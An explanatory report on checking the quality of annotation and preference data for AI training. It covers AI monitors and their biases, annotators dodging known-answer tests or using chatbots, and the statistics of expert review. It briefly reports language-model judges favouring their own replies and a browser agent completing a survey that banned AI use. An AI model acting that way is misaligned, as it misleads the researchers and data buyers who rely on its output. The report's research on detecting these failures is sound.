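Weak monitors make the problem worse because the formula divides by s − f, which is smaller for them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites an earlier result that the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/(s − f)². In the example, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate changes the estimate by 1.3 points. With a monitor that catches half of the errors and wrongly flags 30% of correct labels, the same error changes the estimate by five points.

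The monitor is more useful if the buyer can test it once and then use it on many batches. The test results apply to later batches only if the monitor, its prompt and the kind of work stay the same, and if the planted errors are as hard to detect as real ones. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of planted errors but only 60% of real ones, and flags 5% of correct labels in both cases. If 5% of the real labels are wrong, the monitor will flag 7.75% of them all, and the buyer will calculate an error rate of about 3%.

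Choosing realistic errors is difficult. McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were harder for people to spot than bugs in ordinary ChatGPT answers, and more severe on average. But the only ordinary bugs they could collect were ones an annotator had already caught, which are probably easier to spot than the ones everyone missed. A program that changes labels at random will usually produce errors that are too easy to spot, such as a leopard labelled "bathtub". It's better to copy mistakes that experts have found in earlier batches, though these also leave out any that the experts overlooked.

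### What monitors get wrong

A model that learns from the annotators' labels can learn their mistakes too. If most annotators label statues as human faces, the model will do the same and won't flag those labels. A more powerful model isn't necessarily better at avoiding this. Northcutt and colleagues found that on ImageNet items with wrong labels, NASNet, a large model, matched the original labels more often than the smaller ResNet-18 did, but matched the corrected labels less often. General language models don't depend on one group of annotators in this way, but they also learn from human writing and judgments, so they may share common misconceptions.

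Language models can also favour their own replies, which matters for preference comparisons if the monitor, or a closely related model, wrote one of the two replies. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias by comparing how often a model chose its own reply with how often a panel of three other models chose it. Without such a comparison, a model that writes better replies would look biased just for choosing them.

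The bias was large in small models and mostly small in larger ones. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters chose its own replies 41.7 percentage points more often than the panel did, but the version with 14 billion parameters did so only 2.1 points more often. A 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason step by step also had a bias, of 4.8 points. Style seems to be part of the cause. When another model rewrote all the replies in the same style, the bias of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. The panel is an imperfect standard, since it agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 comparisons. All these models are also now old. A buyer can avoid much of the problem by choosing a monitor from a different family than the models that wrote the replies.

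AI monitors make a different kind of error on specialist material: they can read a technical statement fluently and still miss what is wrong with it. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check of mathematical statements that researchers had translated into a formal language for computers. Numerical tests found many real defects that a language model had missed when comparing the meanings of the original and translated statements. In one dataset, experts confirmed eight of the 12 flags. The other four were false alarms caused by mistakes in adapting the numerical test to the project, so mechanical checks need their own tests. Brunello and colleagues advise trying their method on a small set of verified items before using it on a new dataset or with a new model.

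Finally, people may defer to the monitor. *DALL* (2026) warns of automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, but gives no figures for annotation. The concern is plausible because annotators who see a suggested label are more likely to choose it. McAleese and colleagues point out that an AI critic might remove some human biases but add new ones that are the same across the whole dataset. A reward model could learn such a bias more easily than scattered human mistakes.

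### When a person should decide

These weaknesses have to be weighed against the time and money that human review takes. If each item took 50 minutes, as the program reviews in the CriticGPT study typically did, one person would need about four years of full-time work to review 10,000 items. An AI monitor can read all of them for much less money, and soon enough for the buyer to correct the instructions before the next batch.

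Whether a person needs to confirm a flag depends on what the buyer will do with the flagged label. If correct labels are plentiful, the buyer can drop flagged labels without review, but this will also remove some good data, often unusual or difficult items. In the logic datasets, over 97% of the items that Gemma accepted were correct, but keeping only those would have discarded about half the data. Changing a label is riskier than dropping it, so a person should confirm the new label unless tests on similar data have shown that the model's corrections are reliable.

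A person should always decide before an annotator loses pay or work. With the monitor in the example, a perfect annotator who gives 400 labels will get about 20 flags, and one who gets 5% of them wrong will get about 35. The perfect annotator may get more than 35 if many of their items are unusual. A person should also decide when the monitor is uncertain, when the item is ambiguous or needs expert knowledge, and when the annotator may have a different preference.

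Blind review reduces the pressure to agree with a monitor, just as it does with an annotator. It also helps to mix unflagged items into the same queue without marking them, so the reviewer can't assume every item has a problem.

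## How do annotators pass these checks without doing the work?

Known-answer tasks measure the quality of ordinary work only if annotators do both kinds of task themselves and can't tell them apart. But groups of annotators can learn to recognise the tests, and a single annotator can hand every task to a chatbot without needing to know which ones are tests.

### Recognising the tests

Annotators can identify known-answer tasks as a group by comparing which tasks they were given, because known-answer tasks usually appear more often than ordinary ones. Buyers usually make a small pool of known-answer tasks and show the same ones to many annotators, while an ordinary task goes only to as many people as the buyer wants labels from. Suppose 60 annotators each label 100 ordinary photographs and 20 known-answer ones, and the buyer wants three labels for every ordinary photograph. There are then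 2,000 ordinary photographs, and each appears three times. If the pool contains 100 known-answer photographs, each of those appears 12 times on average. A single annotator can't notice the difference, because they see each photograph only once. To bring the average down to three, the buyer would need a pool of 400 known-answer photographs.

Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters is Gold*, examined how much work a group could avoid this way. They used logs from two real CrowdFlower jobs, in which people had sorted sentences by policy area and political leaning, to simulate what would have happened if the annotators had pooled information about the tasks they saw. The simulated annotators worked only on tasks that looked like tests, and guessed on any test they failed to recognise.

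The larger job had 76,183 labels from 230 people, and about 4% of its distinct tasks had known answers. Once the group had gathered enough information, its members could skip about half of the tasks. Their accuracy on the known-answer tasks fell by about 4% but never averaged below the 70% pass mark. Some versions of the other job had fewer known-answer tasks or fewer labels per ordinary task, and in some of those the members needed to answer only a fifth of the tasks.

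These figures assume that every annotator takes part. If only half do, the group learns at most as much by the end of the job as a full group would by the halfway point.

An annotator who can recognise known-answer tasks can work only on those. Suppose someone recognises 80% of them, gets 95% of those right, and guesses on everything else. With two options per task, their average test score will be 86%, and they will pass a test that requires 16 correct answers out of 20 about 86% of the time. Yet only half of their ordinary labels will be right. Their commitment level, η, is 80% on the tests and zero on the rest of the work.

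It's less clear that people would behave like this. In a later paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco and colleagues report that crowd workers who used their system spent more time on the tasks it marked as tests but didn't neglect the others, and that the overall quality of the work rose. The 2018 simulation is therefore evidence that a group could skip work without being caught, but it doesn't show that annotators usually do. A buyer would still overestimate the quality of ordinary work if people took more care over the tests.

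### Handing the work to a chatbot

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023) gave the first well-known estimate of chatbot use by annotators. The researchers paid people on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, then trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written for an earlier study. Of the 46 new summaries, the classifier classed 33% to 46% as AI-written, depending on the confidence threshold. The sample was small, and the researchers chose the task because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot.

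More recent estimates vary widely between platforms. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform that recruits people mainly for academic research, with about 50 participants on each (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They suspected participants of using AI if those participants had copied questions and pasted in outside text, had pasted something for every open-ended question, or admitted using AI when asked. They suspected 84% of the participants on Mechanical Turk and 8% on Prolific. Nobody knows how many of these suspicions were correct, and some people on Mechanical Turk may have admitted to using AI only because they were clicking at random.

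Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) had more direct evidence in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to 712,930 submissions the workers made between December 2022 and February 2026. A language model judged whether ChatGPT had contributed to the answers. About 68% of the workers had used it on at least one submission, but it affected only 1% of submissions, and the study detected no rise over the period.

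21 people, or 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the affected submissions. The figures imply that even these 21 used ChatGPT on only 5% or 6% of their submissions. The true share of AI-assisted work could be higher, because about three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services, and the researchers didn't have their histories from those services. The share could be lower across Prolific as a whole, because many workers there don't use ChatGPT every week.

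Workers faced almost no consequences. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the affected submissions, about the same share as for other submissions. Among the affected submissions with a recorded payment decision, they also approved all 60 where the instructions had clearly banned AI.

In these cases a person was still at the keyboard, but an AI agent can also fill in a whole form alone. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) report in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* that agents running on small open models passed every attention check in a test survey.

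Researchers disagree about how many participants are really agents. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that a 2025 paper by Westwood overstates its case in warning of a "potential existential threat" to online surveys. Bradley, the chief executive of Prolific, reports that his company's researchers recruited 5,200 people on ten platforms and detected agents at a rate of 1% or less on every platform except Mechanical Turk. Prolific has a commercial interest in this result. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, two of the study's researchers work for the company and a third used to advise it, though an outside researcher called the analysis "rigorous".

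Another preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests for AI on seven platforms. Some of those who failed were human, since 2.4% of people whom the researchers tested in person failed too. If the tests catch every agent and real people fail as often online as in person, agents make up about 3.7% of participants on the platform where 6% failed, and nearly four in ten of those who failed there are human. On the platform where 41% failed, the same correction lowers the estimated share of agents only to about 40%.

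### Why passing proves so little

An annotator who copies a chatbot's answers can pass a test made of known-answer tasks more often than a careful annotator. If the chatbot gets 95% of the tasks right and the pass mark is 16 out of 20, the copier will pass 99.7% of the time, compared with 96% for a careful annotator who is right 90% of the time. Raising the pass mark to 18 widens the gap, with the copier passing 92% of the time and the careful annotator only 68%. The copier can also do well when the buyer asks the same question twice, because a chatbot can give the same answer both times.

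For photographs of cats and dogs, this may not matter much. The labels are about as accurate as the test score suggests, and the buyer mainly loses money by paying a person for work a model could do for less. But buyers collect preference comparisons to find out what people think, and annotators use models for this kind of judgment too. Of the affected submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, 55% included a subjective or personal answer, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation.

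Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B, but a fifth of the labels come from a chatbot that always picks B. A then wins only 56% of comparisons, and the gap between the reward model's scores for A and B shrinks from 0.85 to 0.24. If the chatbot always picks A instead, the gap grows to 1.15. In both cases every annotator may have passed every known-answer task, because passing doesn't show whether a person made the judgment or whose preference the label records.

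Known-answer tasks still catch some people who use chatbots carelessly. Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice reading question that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered correctly. Of the suspected AI users, 67% got it right, compared with 91% of the other participants. The researchers think some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading.

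### Agreement that a chatbot can't explain

Ordinary peer prediction rewards annotators who take the same shortcut, such as copying the same chatbot. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) change the scoring so that agreement from copying a chatbot earns nothing. The buyer has a chatbot label the items, then groups them by the chatbot's label. Within each group, the scoring rewards matches on the same item and subtracts matches between answers to different items, as in the Dasgupta-Ghosh scheme.

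On the comparisons where the buyer's chatbot prefers A, two annotators who copy that chatbot will answer A every time, so they score zero.

Now suppose that most careful people prefer A in 75% of these comparisons and B in the rest, and that two annotators independently side with that majority 80% of the time. They match on the same item 68% of the time. Each answers A 65% of the time, so their answers to different items match 54.5% of the time. Their average score is the difference, 0.135, because they agree about something the chatbot's labels don't capture.

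The researchers tried this on 10,461 preference comparisons labelled by people from Prolific. Nobody knew which annotators had cheated, so the researchers replaced some of them with simulated cheaters. Some copied GPT-4's answers, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common label. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen original annotator scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater, known as the AUC. A method no better than chance would get 0.5 and a perfect one would get 1.

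The new method averaged 0.85, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for simple agreement, the Dawid-Skene method and two other alternatives. But on three sets of labels for hateful, offensive or toxic comments, the best alternative was at most two points behind.

The method has practical weaknesses. The simulated copiers and the buyer both used GPT-4. If annotators copy from a different chatbot, the buyer's labels explain less of the agreement between them. The method also works less well against annotators who combine their own judgment with the chatbot's. Some of the original annotators scored lower than the average cheater, perhaps because their items were difficult or because they had also cheated. An honest annotator whose taste exactly matched the chatbot's would score zero.

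### Sold accounts and data vendors

A buyer may also be wrong about who is doing the work. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker IDs. He also found groups that exchanged advice on getting into surveys. He concluded that apparent bots are often people in other countries who speak little or no English.

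Evidence in particular cases is usually less clear. In Xu and Malkin's study, 41% of participants on Mechanical Turk had closely related internet addresses, while none on Prolific did. This could mean that groups worked together or some people ran several accounts, but the addresses don't prove either.

These findings all come from crowdsourcing and survey platforms. Some preference datasets are collected there, including the one Zhang and colleagues used, but the findings are weak evidence about the large vendors that supply AI companies. A vendor can interview annotators and keep them for months, which should make fraud harder. It also has a commercial reason not to disclose any fraud it discovers. Neither the 1% on Prolific nor the 84% on Mechanical Turk is a sound guess for such a vendor.

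### Matching the defence to the problem

To stop annotators recognising known-answer tasks, the buyer can use a larger pool of these tasks, keep adding new ones and make them look like ordinary work. This is expensive. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of known-answer tasks from 4.4% to 12.4% in one of their jobs would have added 54% to the cost of the labels. A cheaper option is to keep fewer annotators for longer. Entry tests then use up fewer items because there are fewer newcomers, and no annotator sees the same test twice.

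Expert review of randomly chosen ordinary labels works against selective effort, since it doesn't rely on hidden tests.

AI agents have weaknesses that buyers can test for. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes a study by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video-based attention check, compared with 17% of AI agents. Prolific has tried visual illusions, mouse tracking, and questions that an AI could probably answer but most people couldn't. These tests will need updating as agents improve. They also don't stop a person who watches the video and then asks a chatbot which reply is better.

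Asking annotators not to use AI, or asking whether they are AI, also helps. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial browser agents to complete their survey. When the survey asked participants not to use AI, Gemini and Claude each refused all 30 times, while Perplexity completed it in seven of 30 attempts. Across all versions of the survey, the agents said they were AI in 61 of the 63 surveys they finished. The questions take almost no effort to add, although an annotator could tell an agent to lie about being AI.

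Copy-and-paste records are more useful for catching annotators who consult chatbots, but only if the task involves writing. An annotator can ask a chatbot about a preference comparison and click its choice without pasting anything. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, but Prolific's AI-text detector checks only open-ended answers.

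Time records can identify someone who chooses between two long replies in four seconds, but they're much worse at detecting chatbot use. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users took a median of ten minutes and everyone else took six, though this difference could be due to chance. Checco and colleagues also warn that penalising speed will fail some honest people who work fast.

Blocking copy and paste may not stop annotators from using chatbots. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants may still have used one, and 29% gave irrelevant answers or replied to open-ended questions with a word such as "yes".

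Identity checks deal with duplicate and stolen accounts, but unless the buyer repeats them, they can't show that the person who passed is the one doing the work. A shared internet address is weak evidence by itself, because people in the same household or office may have the same one.

### Privacy and false accusations

This kind of monitoring is intrusive. Xu and Malkin recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted, their mouse activity and their internet addresses, and told them so in the consent form. Someone who pasted the wrong thing could have given the researchers part of a private message. Xu and Malkin suggest recording people's screens only as a last resort.

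The share of accusations that are false depends on how common AI use is, just as the share of an AI monitor's flags that are false depends on how common the problem it looks for is. If a check catches all AI use but also flags 2.4% of honest submissions, seven in ten accusations will be false when 1% of submissions involve AI, but fewer than one in 200 will be false when 84% do.

Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence about each worker from many studies, since a few people account for most of the AI use. If an honest person has a 2.4% chance of a false alarm on each of 20 checks, the chance of three or more is about 1%. This assumes false alarms are independent, but someone who always writes in a separate editor and pastes in the result may trigger the same alarm every time, so repeated alarms of that kind add little evidence against them.

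## Why is expert review weak when annotators state preferences?

An expert who disagrees with a preference label may have different tastes from the annotator. Expert review is more informative when careful people agree more often.

### How often careful people agree

In early preference projects, even the researchers who designed the task often disagreed with one another. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project, annotators chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The researchers compared some of these choices with their own, leaving out cases where either person was indifferent. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. Annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points).

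The researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the time on the easiest. One difficult comparison involved two summaries of a post by a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. The first summary covered more of the post but wrongly said that she was unsure whether to try on dresses. The second contained no mistakes but missed the main point. Four annotators chose the first and three chose the second.

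The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), compares annotators with one another rather than with experts. The annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI had not screened, agreed 77.3% of the time.

Anthropic reported a lower figure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), where its researchers agreed with crowd workers about 63% of the time. They checked only about 320 comparisons, so the margin of error is about five points, and they suspected that the sample was unrepresentative. However, Anthropic had already dropped every comparison in which the crowd worker stated the weakest available preference, so the sample should have contained fewer close calls than the raw data.

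The oldest agreement rates look worse than they are because annotators chose among four options, so random choices would match only 25% of the time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers agreed with annotators 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Corrected for chance as in kappa, 46% agreement on four options is 0.28, about the same as the 0.26 for Anthropic's 63% agreement on two options.

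All these projects used models much weaker than today's, but later studies also found plenty of disagreement. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compares highly trained in-house annotators with outside ones on 209 pairs of responses. Annotators could call the first response better, worse or equally good. The two groups gave the same answer 70% of the time and opposite answers 4.5% of the time, so most of their disagreements were about whether one response was better than the other or the two were equally good.

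Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate computer science course relabel 720 of Anthropic's comparisons. Two people labelled each comparison and could say they had no preference. The two gave the same answer 59% of the time and chose opposite responses 19% of the time. Stricter instructions might have raised agreement, since Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined.

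Annotators also disagree for reasons other than taste. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 Prolific workers scored single responses from AI assistants, and their agreement was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32 between each person and the average of the others). The researchers reviewed cases where the workers and an AI judge disagreed, and tended to side with the AI. They suggest the workers may have lacked knowledge or spent too little time.

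An expert's choice is therefore a poor answer key, but the buyer can still learn something from it, because a careful annotator should usually agree with the expert more often than someone who guesses. The buyer needs to know how large that difference is.

### The commitment-level model

Liu and colleagues answer this with a simple model. An annotator judges a share η of the comparisons carefully, which is their commitment level, and flips a coin on the rest. Let p be the chance that a careful annotator prefers the first response, and q the chance that the expert does. A careful annotator and the expert agree if both prefer the first response or both prefer the second:

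pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½)

A coin flip matches the expert's choice half the time, whatever the expert prefers. Weighting the two cases by η and 1 − η gives

P(agree) = η[½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½)] + (1 − η)/2 = (1 + cη)/2

where c is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½) over all the comparisons.

The number c measures how much the expert's opinion reveals about the annotator's care. It is 1 if careful people and the expert always make the same choice, and 0 if careful people split evenly on every comparison. In the second case, a careful annotator and a coin-flipper each agree with the expert half the time, so no amount of expert review can tell them apart.

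If the expert has unusual tastes, c can be negative. Suppose a careful annotator has a 70% chance of preferring the first response and the expert has a 30% chance. The careful annotator will agree with the expert 42% of the time, less often than someone who guesses would.

### How many comparisons the expert must review

Suppose a buyer wants to distinguish an annotator who judges every comparison carefully (η = 1) from one who guesses on a fifth of them (η = 0.8). The buyer sets a minimum rate of agreement with the expert. The annotator with η = 0.8 should have only a 5% chance of reaching it, and the fully careful annotator should have an 80% chance. If a₀ and a₁ are the agreement rates the formula predicts for the two annotators, the number of comparisons to review is approximately

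n = [(1.645√(a₀(1 − a₀)) + 0.842√(a₁(1 − a₁))) / (a₁ − a₀)]²

This is the standard normal approximation. Combining it with Liu and colleagues' agreement formula gives the sample sizes in the table below, which are not in their paper. For simplicity, p and q are equal and the same for every comparison.

| Chance of preferring the first response (p = q) | Agreement if η = 0.8 | Agreement if η = 1 | Comparisons to review |
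|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 51.6% | 52.0% | about 96,000 |
| 70% | 56.4% | 58.0% | about 5,900 |
| 80% | 64.4% | 68.0% | about 1,100 |
| 90% | 75.6% | 82.0% | about 260 |
| 95% | 82.4% | 90.5% | about 116 |

When the first response has a 95% chance of being preferred, the buyer can judge an annotator from an ordinary sample. At 70%, the two annotators' agreement rates differ by only 1.6 percentage points, so the expert must review about 5,900 comparisons. An annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week would need almost six weeks to make that many, about the length of the typical contract Lambert describes. Even with that many comparisons, a fifth of fully careful annotators would fail the review.

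It's much easier to catch someone who guesses on everything. With the same error rates, this takes about 240 comparisons at 70% and eight at 95%.

Agreement rates from real projects allow a rough estimate of c. If the OpenAI researchers who agreed 73% of the time were all careful, c was about 0.46 for their summaries, and an expert would need to review about 610 comparisons. If the crowd workers were all careful, Anthropic's 63% agreement rate would mean a c of 0.26, and an expert would need to review about 2,200.

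But they may not have been, because an agreement rate of 63% would also fit a c of 0.46 and annotators who guessed 43% of the time. Agreement with the expert gives the buyer only the product cη, so the buyer has to find c in some other way before calculating η.

A small mistake about c can be very unfair to an annotator. When c is 0.16, as in the 70% example, each percentage point of agreement changes the estimate of η by 12.5 points. If a fully careful annotator has slightly different tastes from the expert and agrees 54% of the time instead of 58%, the buyer will conclude that this person guesses on half the comparisons.

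Asking several experts about each comparison reduces the number of comparisons needed, but it can increase the total number of judgments. In the 70% example, the majority of three experts favours the first response 78.4% of the time, which reduces the number of comparisons from 5,900 to about 2,900. Each comparison takes three judgments, so the experts have to make about 8,600 in total, nearly 50% more than with one expert per comparison.

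### What real datasets suggest

Liu and colleagues also calculated how well any test could do on four real datasets. For an annotator with commitment level η₀ and a better one with η₁, the chance of passing the first plus the chance of failing the second is at least

½ exp(−nD)

where n is the number of comparisons reviewed. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how different the two annotators' labels look on an average comparison. Close calls make D small, so the errors fall slowly as the expert reviews more.

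On three of the datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), this lower limit took 100 to 500 comparisons to fall to a reasonable level. Liu and colleagues say most comparisons in these datasets have no clear winner. One pair in HelpSteer, for example, consists of two similar short histories of the bed. The fourth dataset, Skywork, needed far fewer comparisons because most of its pairs do have a clear winner.

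These figures are very optimistic because they assume an ideal test, one given the exact share of careful people who prefer each response. In the 70% example, the formula shows that no test can achieve the error rates in the table with fewer than about 190 comparisons. A reviewer who always knew which response most people preferred, and counted how often the annotator chose it, would need about 850. An expert who knows only their own preference would need 5,900.

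The limits also depend on how Liu and colleagues estimated those shares, since nobody knows the true shares. For PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, they used the predictions of reward models, adjusted to match how often each kind of response had won in the data. They used people's scores for each response in HelpSteer and GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback.

Adjusting predictions to match real labels could make expert review look harder than it is. If annotators guessed on a fifth of the comparisons, a response that 95% of careful people prefer would win only 86% of the time in the data, so the comparison would look closer than it is. The UltraFeedback scores measure how clear the choice was to GPT-4, and people might have found it easier or harder.

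Even a few hundred reviews per annotator every week would be too many for most buyers. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that could afford that many might as well have the experts annotate, and would then need a way to check them. They instead propose showing annotators some comparisons twice, and also study how to base pay on the results.

### When careless annotators don't flip coins

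The model assumes that careless annotators choose at random, which isn't true of someone who always picks the longer reply. If the expert prefers the longer reply 65% of the time, this annotator will agree with the expert 65% of the time. In the 70% example, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert only 58% of the time, so the careless one would look better.

According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's crowd workers often preferred responses that contained web addresses that didn't work. This mistake was clearly not random, and a reward model trained on these choices could learn to give false references higher scores. An expert who also doesn't try the links will agree with the annotators and miss the problem.

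Another assumption of the model is that each annotator is equally careful on every comparison. Suppose half the comparisons are clear (p = q = 0.95) and half are close calls (p = q = 0.55). An annotator who is careful on the clear ones and guesses on the close calls will agree with the expert 70.25% of the time. A fully careful annotator will agree 70.5% of the time, and the expert has almost no chance of noticing the difference. An annotator who guesses on the clear ones and is careful on the close calls will agree only 50.25% of the time, despite also guessing on half the comparisons.

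Guessing on close calls is harder for an expert to detect, but it also does less harm. A careful annotator's labels would split 55 to 45 on these comparisons, and a guesser's would split 50 to 50. Annotators' care matters much more for training a reward model when one response is clearly better, which is also when an expert can best tell whether they were careful.

The model also can't distinguish lack of skill from carelessness. If an annotator reads every response closely but can't follow the mathematics, their commitment level is 1, yet the buyer would calculate a low η.

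Finally, c can depend on how the buyer asks the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same people compare responses in pairs and, separately, score each response from 1 to 5. Overall agreement was similar, but the items that annotators strongly disagreed about were mostly different in the two formats. The correlation between an item's disagreement in one format and in the other was only 0.2. A buyer who changes the format should therefore estimate c again.

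### Where expert review still works

Expert review works much better when the right choice doesn't depend on taste. Suppose a company's policy says that the chatbot must never recommend a dose of a prescription drug, and one of two responses does. An expert who knows the policy can call the wrong choice a mistake. If every comparison were like this and the expert made no errors, a fully careful and competent annotator would always agree with the expert, while someone who guessed on a fifth of the comparisons would disagree on about 10%. If an annotator made 29 correct choices in a row, the reviewer could then rule out guessing at that rate with 95% confidence.

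Annotators sometimes agree more about safety than about helpfulness. In *RMB* (2024), a set of tests for reward models, students agreed 86% of the time on which response was less harmful and 70% on which was more helpful. *Athena* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.76 for safety and 0.44 for helpfulness, and attributes the gap to annotators' differing ideas of what "helpful" means. However, the *Athena* annotators judged the actions of AI agents rather than comparing pairs of responses.

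But safety questions don't always produce more agreement. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. When they had to weigh both in a single choice, agreement fell to 61.7%. The share of labels that passed a quality inspection also fell, from at least 90% to below 80%.

Splitting the question could therefore reduce the number of comparisons an expert has to review. If these crowd workers were all careful and an expert would agree with them as often as they agreed with one another, the expert would have to review about 2,700 comparisons to distinguish η = 0.8 from η = 1 with the combined question, but only about 950 for helpfulness alone. The improvement probably comes from no longer asking annotators to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, which the instructions had left to each of them.

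Facts can settle a comparison too, if the expert checks them. An expert who runs the code or follows the links adds more than a second opinion. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference-data project, reports that people who worked without AI tools did worse than people who used them, particularly on objective tasks such as mathematics and programming. An error that the expert finds isn't necessarily the annotator's fault, though. Anthropic told its crowd workers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, so a dead link that they missed may reflect the instructions more than their effort.

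Experts can also review an annotator's reasons for a choice. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, annotators preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the news site's summary, which surprised the researchers. The researchers looked at 143 of these judgments and found 20 in which the annotators had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher. After reading the annotators' explanations, they found that the judgments made sense. Thirteen of the 20 summaries left out a key point, and ten included information that wasn't in the article. If the researchers had seen only the ratings, they could easily have blamed the annotators.

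In the same project, agreement between researchers rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Some of this increase may come from people noticing mistakes they had missed, and some from one person persuading another about a matter of taste. A buyer can separate the two by asking reviewers to record why they changed their minds.

Annotators should also be able to answer a reviewer, so that someone with an unusual but sound reason for a preference can defend it. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second annotator often sent detailed written feedback to the first, who could respond.

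An expert can need far fewer items when reviewing annotators' reasons instead of their choices. Suppose the expert accepts 95% of the explanations annotators write after a careful judgment, but only 20% of those they invent after guessing. An annotator with η = 1 will pass 95% of the time, and one with η = 0.8 will pass 80% of the time. The expert needs just over 30 explanations to tell them apart, even if careful people split 70 to 30 on every comparison. However, someone who gets a chatbot to write the explanations may pass without having read either response.

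## Can preference comparisons have known answers?

Expert review of preferences takes so many comparisons mainly because many are close calls. A buyer can avoid these by testing annotators only on comparisons that nearly all careful people would answer the same way, and recording that answer in advance.

### Three ways to make them

The most direct way to get comparisons with known answers is to look for them in ordinary data. Several trusted people label each comparison, and the buyer keeps the ones on which they all agree. This takes many reviewers. If 90% of careful people prefer response A, five reviewers will all choose it 59% of the time, so the comparison will often end up in the answer key even though one careful annotator in ten would get it "wrong". Keeping such a comparison out 95% of the time would take 29 reviewers.

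The buyer can also pair a good response with one deliberately made worse. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built a set of 419 comparisons called LLMBar to test AI models that judge other models' responses. In each comparison, one response follows the user's instruction and the other doesn't. For 47 comparisons, the researchers used GPT-4 to write a response that looked good but was unhelpful or incorrect. This was difficult because most of GPT-4's attempts were either correct or obviously wrong. For another 134, they had a weak model answer the instruction and paired its response with a more polished answer to a similar but different instruction. They then examined every comparison and changed or discarded any that had no clear answer.

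Two researchers who hadn't built the set labelled a random sample of 80 comparisons and agreed on 75 of them, or 94%. Zeng and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% and 66% for two ordinary preference datasets. Agreement was higher partly because the two researchers had to pick the response that better followed the user's instruction, rather than the one they liked more. An annotator choosing by taste could reasonably prefer a lively answer even if it addressed a slightly different question.

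Finally, a written rule or a fact can settle a comparison. Lambert's example is a request for a short poem about a goldfish, with the condition that every sentence starts with the letter "g". The buyer has a model write one poem from the full request and another from the request without the condition, then shows annotators both poems under the full request. Only the first poem meets the condition. In mathematics, the buyer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one.

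In Lambert's example, the poem that followed the rule was also the better poem, so an annotator could have chosen it without noticing the rule. To test whether annotators apply a rule, the buyer needs pairs in which the response that breaks it is otherwise at least as good. Many rules are also less exact than this one. *AIR* (2025) describes yes-or-no questions written for each prompt, which it calls only "approximately objective criteria". One is whether a list of bullet points is tailored to a growth marketing agency, which requires someone to decide what counts as tailored.

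### Screening annotators against researchers' labels

AI developers have also used their own researchers' choices as an answer key when hiring annotators. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement on comparisons. *Llama 2* (2023) describes four tests at Meta. In one, candidates graded and ranked responses in 31 questions that team members had already answered, and passed if they agreed with the team on more than 26. Another test, which covered sensitive topics and ranking, required 80% agreement. Chalkidis cautions that Meta may have used these tests only for people who wrote example responses, not for those who labelled preference data.

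*Eye of Judgement* (2025), which evaluates Russian-language models, used a similar exam. Supervisors in each subject prepared tasks and reference answers, and candidates needed a match of 0.7 to pass.

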